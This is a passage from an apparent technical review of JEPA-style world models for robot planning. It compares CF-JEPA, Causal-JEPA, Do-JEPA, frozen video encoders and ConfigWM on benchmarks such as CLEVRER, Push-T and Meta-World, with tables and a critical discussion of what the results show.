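The reverse case is more serious. Some things affect the task but cannot be moved by the agent, such as the Reacher target that StarWM's masks lost. This is one reason inverse dynamics alone is not sufficient for control, as Rakelly and colleagues showed.

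CF-JEPA's tests avoid the problem because the agent receives the goal as an image. In this version of Reacher, the agent succeeds by matching the joint angles in that image, so it never has to find a marker in the scene. If the goal were a coloured spot on the table, the encoder could place it in $z^u$, which the planner does not use.

CF-JEPA could not foresee a collision with a moving obstacle stored in $z^u$, because neither the planner nor the network that predicts $z^c$ uses $z^u$. Byrd and colleagues say that the model would need to be extended if a person worked next to the robot, because the two parts of the scene would then affect each other. They also note that CF-JEPA can't deal with objects that hide the task from the camera.

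The forward loss may offer some protection. According to Levy and colleagues, a JEPA can keep an unpredictable feature if it helps to predict other features the model keeps. For example, a traffic light may change at random, but its colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride on or stop. In their experiments, such a feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting the others. By the same reasoning, CF-JEPA's forward loss would favour storing an obstacle in $z^c$ if the obstacle often stopped the arm in the training recordings. This mechanism would not preserve a static goal marker, because the marker never affects the arm.

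### Causal-JEPA: hiding whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces C-JEPA, a model that focuses on relations between objects. A frozen encoder first divides each image into slots, vectors that each describe one object or the background. During training, the model hides the recent history of some slots and keeps only their earliest state, which identifies the missing object for the predictor. The predictor must recover the hidden states from the other objects and predict the future of all the objects. When the model is in use, the predictor receives the full history.

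Without masking, a predictor can often succeed by extrapolating each object's own motion. If masking hides a ball's path, the predictor has to infer that path from the objects the ball hit.

Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a certain object. Each video had seven slots. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with two encoders, first for all questions and then for counterfactual ones.

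| Hidden objects | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 / 47.7 | 77.3 / 41.1 |
| 1 | 84.0 / 49.7 | 78.4 / 43.1 |
| 2 | 84.6 / 50.3 | 83.9 / 60.2 |
| 3 | 87.6 / 63.6 | 79.0 / 43.8 |
| 4 | 89.4 / 68.8 | 73.3 / 34.1 |

Masking objects helped most on counterfactual questions, raising scores by up to 21 points. The best number of objects to mask depended on the encoder. With SAVi, masking four was worse than masking none.

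On Push-T, C-JEPA succeeded in 88.7 per cent of trials, compared with 76.0 per cent for the same model without masking and 91.3 per cent for DINO-WM. C-JEPA used about 1 per cent as many numbers as DINO-WM to represent each image, and took 673 seconds to plan 50 trajectories, while DINO-WM took 5,763.

None of these tests changed the scene's appearance between training and testing. C-JEPA also has no rule for deciding that an object is irrelevant, so if the encoder recognises a distractor as an object, the distractor gets a slot and the model learns to predict it.

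### Is masking an intervention?

Masking an object hides it from the predictor but does not remove it from the world. In the recorded video, the hidden ball still hits the other objects, and their movements reflect those collisions. Nam and colleagues describe masking as an intervention on what the predictor can observe, which leaves the process that generates the data unchanged. They do not claim that the model identifies causes. The variables the model relies on may include effects of the hidden object, or variables that only share a cause with it.

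In the earlier example of a draught that moves both a curtain and a ball, masking the ball would train the predictor to infer the ball's position from the curtain, which fails once someone ties the curtain back. Masking could not have revealed this problem, because the curtain hung free in every training video. The gains on counterfactual questions show that the predictor learns useful relations between objects through masking, and in CLEVRER these relations are mostly real collisions.

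Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, intervene on the world itself. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it forwards twice, with the same random events but a different action. The model learns to predict the difference between the two resulting embeddings,

$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing},$$

where $a_\varnothing$ is a reference action such as doing nothing. A background that looks the same in both runs adds nothing to this difference, provided its contribution to the embedding does not depend on the rest of the scene.

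On Push-T, Do-JEPA used the same kind of slots as C-JEPA and had a prediction error 30 per cent lower than that of a masking model, which was no better than chance at telling which objects would respond to an action. But Do-JEPA also learned from a second simulated future for each state, which masking does not use. Resani and Shi therefore ran a stricter comparison with LeWM, in which both versions trained on the same pairs of futures but only one learned the difference between them. That version's error in predicting the effects of actions was 28 per cent lower.

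In a block-pushing simulator, learning the difference made the predicted effects 66 per cent less sensitive to irrelevant visual context. But when the link between that context and the outcome was reversed for the test, the error in predicted effects fell by only 4 per cent on average. Training this way from the start also raised the ordinary prediction error by about half, although fine-tuning an already trained model avoided that increase. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which a real robot cannot do.

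Even with exact interventions, controllability cannot identify relevant features that the actions don't affect. A goal marker that neither action moves cancels out of $\Delta z$, as does the wallpaper. Do-JEPA also keeps the ordinary prediction loss, so its latent state can still record the marker, but that loss gives the marker no priority over the wallpaper.

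## Frozen video encoders and planning tests: three training objectives compared

CF-JEPA, like most of the models discussed so far, trains its encoder and predictor on the same recordings. A designer can instead freeze the parameters of an encoder already trained on a large collection of videos and train only a predictor for the effects of actions. ReCoRe's strongest competitor used frozen image features from Grounding DINO in a similar way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a larger example, in which 62 hours of unlabelled robot video were enough to train the predictor. Given a series of subgoals, the resulting model could plan how to grasp and move objects in new environments.

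In such a system, the planner can use only the information that the frozen encoder passes on. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that information depends on the encoder's original training objective.

### Four encoders and one planner

Each of their four encoders has about 300 million parameters.

- V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video.
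- VideoMAEv2, the model from *VideoMAE V2* (2023), also learned from videos with hidden parts, but by reconstructing the missing pixels.
- VideoPrism learned in two stages, which Zhao, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *VideoPrism*, describe. A contrastive loss first matched videos with texts about them. The encoder then received videos with hidden parts and learned to predict the embeddings that the first-stage encoder gives to the complete videos.

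Alrasheed and colleagues trained the same small predictor, with 3.2 million parameters, on each frozen encoder. They used expert demonstrations of two simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, opening a drawer and closing a door. The planner searched as PlaNet does, comparing 100 five-step action sequences in each of three rounds. Its targets were a series of intermediate images from an expert's successful run, which help considerably more than a single image of the goal.

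They then altered the camera images with impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), artificial snow or blanked-out patches. In another test, the robot had to open a window, a task no predictor had been trained on. The table gives the number of successful episodes, out of 40 for the window task and 60 for each of the other conditions.

| Encoder | Unaltered | Noise | Snow | Patches | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
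| V-JEPA 2.1 | 59 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 34 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VideoPrism | 19 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Across the three altered conditions, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, V-JEPA 2 completed 40, VideoPrism 12 and VideoMAEv2 only 1. VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 scored low even though their features contained information about the simulated scene. A linear probe on either encoder's features could locate the object to within about 2 centimetres, compared with about 1 centimetre for the V-JEPA encoders and 8 for a probe on the raw pixels.

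The results for individual tasks are less impressive than the totals. In snow, V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door in 28 of 30 episodes. Those were its only successes in that condition, so it never opened the drawer. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that pushing a door tolerates errors that grasping a handle does not.

They also tested whether the planner needed the learned predictor by replacing it with an untrained one. With V-JEPA 2 and unaltered images, the robot still closed the door in 27 of 30 episodes, compared with 28 for the trained predictor. Success on that task is therefore no evidence of learned dynamics. In the other cases they checked, including V-JEPA 2.1 in snow, success fell to zero with the untrained predictor.

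The experiment degrades images with noise, snow and missing patches. It therefore tests tolerance to poor images more than the ability to ignore irrelevant content, such as new wallpaper or a moving background.

### Stable embeddings can be useless

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the encoders without a planner on Something-Something v2, which has more than 220,000 videos of people handling objects. Its 174 classes include pairs that differ only in direction, such as pushing something to the left or to the right. They trained a probe of the same size for each encoder to name the action. On unaltered videos, the probes' accuracy was 71.8 per cent with V-JEPA 2.1, 70.1 with V-JEPA 2, 51.8 with VideoMAEv2 and 29.9 with VideoPrism. The order was the same on corrupted videos and on a second dataset of kitchen activities.

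The similarity between a video's embeddings before and after an alteration is one measure of invariance, but high similarity does not guarantee high probe accuracy. VideoPrism did best by this measure. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half of the blocks in each video, the cosine similarity between its embeddings stayed above 0.98. The probe's accuracy was only 2.7 per cent with VideoPrism, compared with 46.1 per cent with V-JEPA 2.1, whose embeddings had changed more.

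A component common to all embeddings can produce this combination. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a video-specific vector of length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of two unrelated videos is then 100/101, or about 0.99, even though their video-specific vectors have a similarity of zero. VideoPrism's embeddings may have such a common component, because even replacing the video with pure noise left a similarity above 0.77. A similarity score therefore means little unless we know how similar the embeddings of unrelated videos are. This also applies to the cosine similarities that Khan reported for the farm robot's forecasts.

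Two further tests concern information that a planner is likely to need. One plays a video backwards, which keeps every frame but turns a push into a pull. Alrasheed and colleagues scored each encoder by multiplying the change in its embedding by the share of changed answers that named the opposite action. The V-JEPA encoders scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

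The other test used 22 classes of pretended or failed actions, such as pretending to pick something up, where the main clue may be a missing contact between hand and object. The V-JEPA encoders beat VideoMAEv2 on almost all of these classes. Training without pixel reconstruction evidently did not make them lose this fine detail.

### How far the comparison isolates the objective

Both V-JEPA encoders were trained to predict embeddings, but V-JEPA 2.1 completed 43 more of the 180 altered episodes than V-JEPA 2. That gap is larger than the 39-episode gap between V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, so details other than the broad type of objective can evidently matter a great deal. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed several things at once. Their loss covers visible as well as hidden parts of the video and applies at several layers of the encoder, and they trained on both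 images and videos. V-JEPA 2.1 also gave the predictor a finer grid, with 576 positions instead of 256.

The amount of training data is another possible explanation. To test it, Alrasheed and colleagues added the original V-JEPA, which was trained on about 2 million clips, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. The two models had almost the same accuracy on Something-Something v2, where the original V-JEPA scored 70.3 per cent. On the kitchen videos it scored 68.6 per cent, 9 points below V-JEPA 2 but still above VideoMAEv2's 59.3. VideoMAEv2 was trained on the order of a million videos, so its comparison with the original V-JEPA is reasonably fair on quantity. However, the planning results do not include the original V-JEPA, so the amount of data could still explain the differences there.

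The results for VideoPrism are harder to trust. On Something-Something v2, Zhao and colleagues reported 63.6 per cent accuracy for a smaller frozen VideoPrism and 68.5 per cent for a larger one, while Alrasheed and colleagues measured 29.9 per cent for a size in between. The two teams used different probes, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A problem with the set-up could also have affected the planning test. Zhao and colleagues measured 56.1 per cent for a larger version of VideoMAEv2, which is compatible with the newer figure of 51.8 per cent.

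VideoPrism is also a poor representative of contrastive learning. Its contrastive stage matches videos with text, which tends to describe appearance more than motion. Its other stage predicts embeddings, much as V-JEPA does. TPC and CoRe instead contrast predictions across time. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning suppresses the direction of time by treating temporally altered copies of a video as positive pairs, but Zhao and colleagues describe no such pairs in VideoPrism's training. VideoPrism's failure is therefore not evidence against the contrastive losses in earlier world models.

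The comparison with VideoMAEv2 better supports predicting embeddings instead of pixels, though the encoders still differ in resolution, clip length and the selection of training videos. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge these differences and do not claim to have measured the effect of the objective alone. It is also uncertain how widely the planning results apply, because they come from two training tasks and one new task in a single simulator.

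### Colour and shape changes in Push-T

A model that plans well in a familiar scene can fail after a simple change of colour. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides software for testing this by changing one property of a simulated scene at a time. The paper demonstrates the software on Push-T with LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM, all trained on the same expert recordings.

When the start and goal came from expert recordings, LeWM succeeded 94 per cent of the time, DINO-WM 92 per cent and PLDM 78 per cent. Success rates were much lower when the start and goal came from recordings of random actions, even though the scene looked the same. The table shows how changes in appearance affected success rates (in per cent) in this harder setting.

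| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The background colour is clearly a nuisance factor, but LeWM and PLDM lost almost all their success when it changed. LeWM coped better with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones. Maes and colleagues suggest this is because the goal marker in the training scene is green, so that colour was already in the encoder's training images. The shape changes test invariance less clearly, because a block with a different shape also moves differently when the robot pushes it.

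DINO-WM's frozen, pretrained encoder did not make its planning reliable. Its scores changed little with most colours, but its score before the changes was only 20 per cent, so it could not fall far. The scores for the changed scenes are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests about 50 trials each, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Maes and colleagues also added coloured squares to the image as distractors. The models tolerated a few squares, then failed increasingly often. Maes and colleagues describe the decline as quadratic. If two squares lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, for example, four would lower it by 8 and eight by 32. The software places the squares at random, so they can cover the block or the pusher. Part of the decline may therefore come from missing information, which no invariance could restore.

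### Prediction error is a poor guide to success

Maes and colleagues tested whether better predictions go with successful plans in two world models, LeWM and PLDM. They compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans for 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert recordings from the training set, new expert recordings, recordings of random actions, and random actions in scenes with all the changes in appearance at once. The errors grew as the setting became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

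This can happen because a planner only has to rank the candidate action sequences correctly. Suppose sequence A would end at a distance of 1 from the goal and sequence B at a distance of 2. A model that predicts distances of 3 and 4 is off by 2 for each sequence but correctly chooses A, while a model that predicts 1.6 and 1.4 is off by only 0.6 for each but chooses B. A model can also have a low error because its latent state omits the block, so it never has to predict how the block will move.

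Alrasheed and colleagues used a probe to read the object's position from latent states predicted with frozen encoders. After five steps, the length of the planner's search, the average error was 19 millimetres with V-JEPA 2.1 and 22 millimetres with VideoMAEv2. With unaltered images, however, the planner succeeded in 59 of 60 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1 and in only 21 with VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA 2 had the smallest error of the three, at 14.5 millimetres, but the planner did much worse with it than with V-JEPA 2.1 when the images were altered.

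### Distractors that look like the target

Background videos and coloured squares look different from the object that matters, so an encoder could learn to ignore them by their appearance. *World Models with Configurable Perception* removes most of that difference by using distractors that look like the object. It uses three tasks from the CF-JEPA comparison: Push-T, Cube and Two-Room, where the agent is a ball. The researchers cut the target object out of other recordings, changed its colour and pasted it into the scene, where it follows its original path. Extra balls move around Two-Room, and extra T-shaped blocks slide across Push-T. In Cube, the image becomes a grid of complete scenes, each with its own robot arm.

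The nine difficulty levels range from zero to eight distractors. The actions, the goal and the target's path are the same at every level. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without distractors and then with eight, for models trained and tested at the same level. DINOv2-WM combines a frozen vision network with the same kind of predictor as LeWM. ConfigWM is the researchers' own model.

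| Task | Random actions | LeWM | DINOv2-WM | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 30.0 | 100.0 / 40.7 | 98.0 / 52.7 | 97.3 / 94.0 |
| Push-T | 4.0 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 58.7 / 4.0 | 49.3 / 36.0 |
| Cube | 53.3 | 80.7 / 52.7 | 81.3 / 53.3 | 83.3 / 68.0 |

With eight distractors, LeWM and DINOv2-WM did no better than random actions on Push-T and Cube. Training with distractors sometimes lowered success rates. On Push-T with one extra block, LeWM succeeded in 22 per cent of trials after training without distractors, but only 4 per cent after training with the extra block. The distractors move smoothly along realistic paths, so they are probably predictable enough for LeWM's loss to favour storing them.

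### Why no fixed invariance can choose the target

If two objects look exactly alike, no encoder can tell from a single image which of them matters. Suppose two identical balls are at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the target is the first one. Swapping the balls produces the same image, $o(p_1, p_2) = o(p_2, p_1)$, so for any encoder $f$,

$$f\big(o(p_1, p_2)\big) = f\big(o(p_2, p_1)\big).$$

The embedding is the same whether the target is at position 2 and the distractor at 8 or the other way round. If both cases are equally likely, the guess with the lowest squared error is 5, where there is no ball. More training data would not help, because the image does not show which ball is the target.

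The balls can be told apart by colour, but which one is relevant depends on the task. If the task is to move the red ball, the blue ball's position is a nuisance factor, and vice versa. An encoder that always discards the blue ball fails when the task is to move it. An encoder that keeps both balls can support either task, but it is not invariant to the distractor in either. In the training data for ConfigWM and its competitors, the target's colour varied between recordings, so a model could not learn that one colour always marks the target.

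In Two-Room, the agent's commands could supply the missing information. They move only one of the balls, so a model could find the target by checking which ball responds. Inverse dynamics rewards an encoder for recording this information, but the comparison does not include SMWM or CF-JEPA. Commands are not enough if a robot can reach two identical cubes. It can move both, so only a goal, a reward or an instruction determines which one it should move.

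### Choosing the target with an instruction

ConfigWM receives a short text such as "red ball" along with each image. Its encoder learns from pairs of images, one with distractors and one showing only the named object and its surroundings. A frozen vision network embeds the clean image, and an InfoNCE loss trains the encoder to produce a matching embedding from the image with distractors and the text.

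VIGOR also matches altered images with clean ones, but each of its altered images has only one correct match. In ConfigWM's training data, some images contain nine balls, and each of these images is paired with nine texts and nine clean images, one per text. For each text, the clean images for the other eight serve as negatives. Because the nine-ball image is the same in all nine cases, the encoder can identify the right match only by using the text. ConfigWM then freezes this encoder and trains a predictor like LeWM's on its output.

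To check that the planner depends on the text, they replaced the text with the name of another object in the scene. Average success with distractors fell from 67.8 to 31.6 per cent, close to the 29.1 per cent for random actions. Probes also recovered the target's position and other physical properties almost equally well at every difficulty level. Across models and levels, probe accuracy correlated strongly with planning success (0.89 on average), so it may be a better guide to planning success than prediction error. However, two of the six models in this analysis were versions of ConfigWM, which did well on both measures and may account for much of the correlation.

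ConfigWM has two advantages over the other models, the text and the paired images. Without a version that has the pairs but not the text, we can't tell how much each contributes, although the wrong-text test shows that the text is essential. ConfigWM also kept almost all of its performance when its predictor had trained only in clean scenes, scoring 96.7 per cent in Two-Room with eight distractors. But its encoder had trained on pairs from every difficulty level, so this does not show that it can handle a new kind of distractor.

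The target and the distractors always had different colours, and the text identified the target by its colour. If there were two red balls, "red ball" would describe both. Selecting the target also lowered success on Push-T without distractors, where ConfigWM succeeded in 49.3 per cent of trials, compared with 81.3 per cent for LeWM.

The researchers also trained the encoder on real images from robots, head-mounted cameras and instructional videos, using an image-editing model to insert irrelevant objects. They compared four large vision networks, including a version of V-JEPA 2.1, before and after this training. They used a linear probe to detect the inserted objects from each network's features and measured its accuracy by average precision, a score between 0 and 1. The original V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.54, about the same as the other networks, so its tolerance of noise and snow did not mean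 that it ignored irrelevant objects. After training with text and paired images, the score fell to 0.38, while the score for objects relevant to the task stayed at about 0.60. The researchers did not test planning with these encoders.
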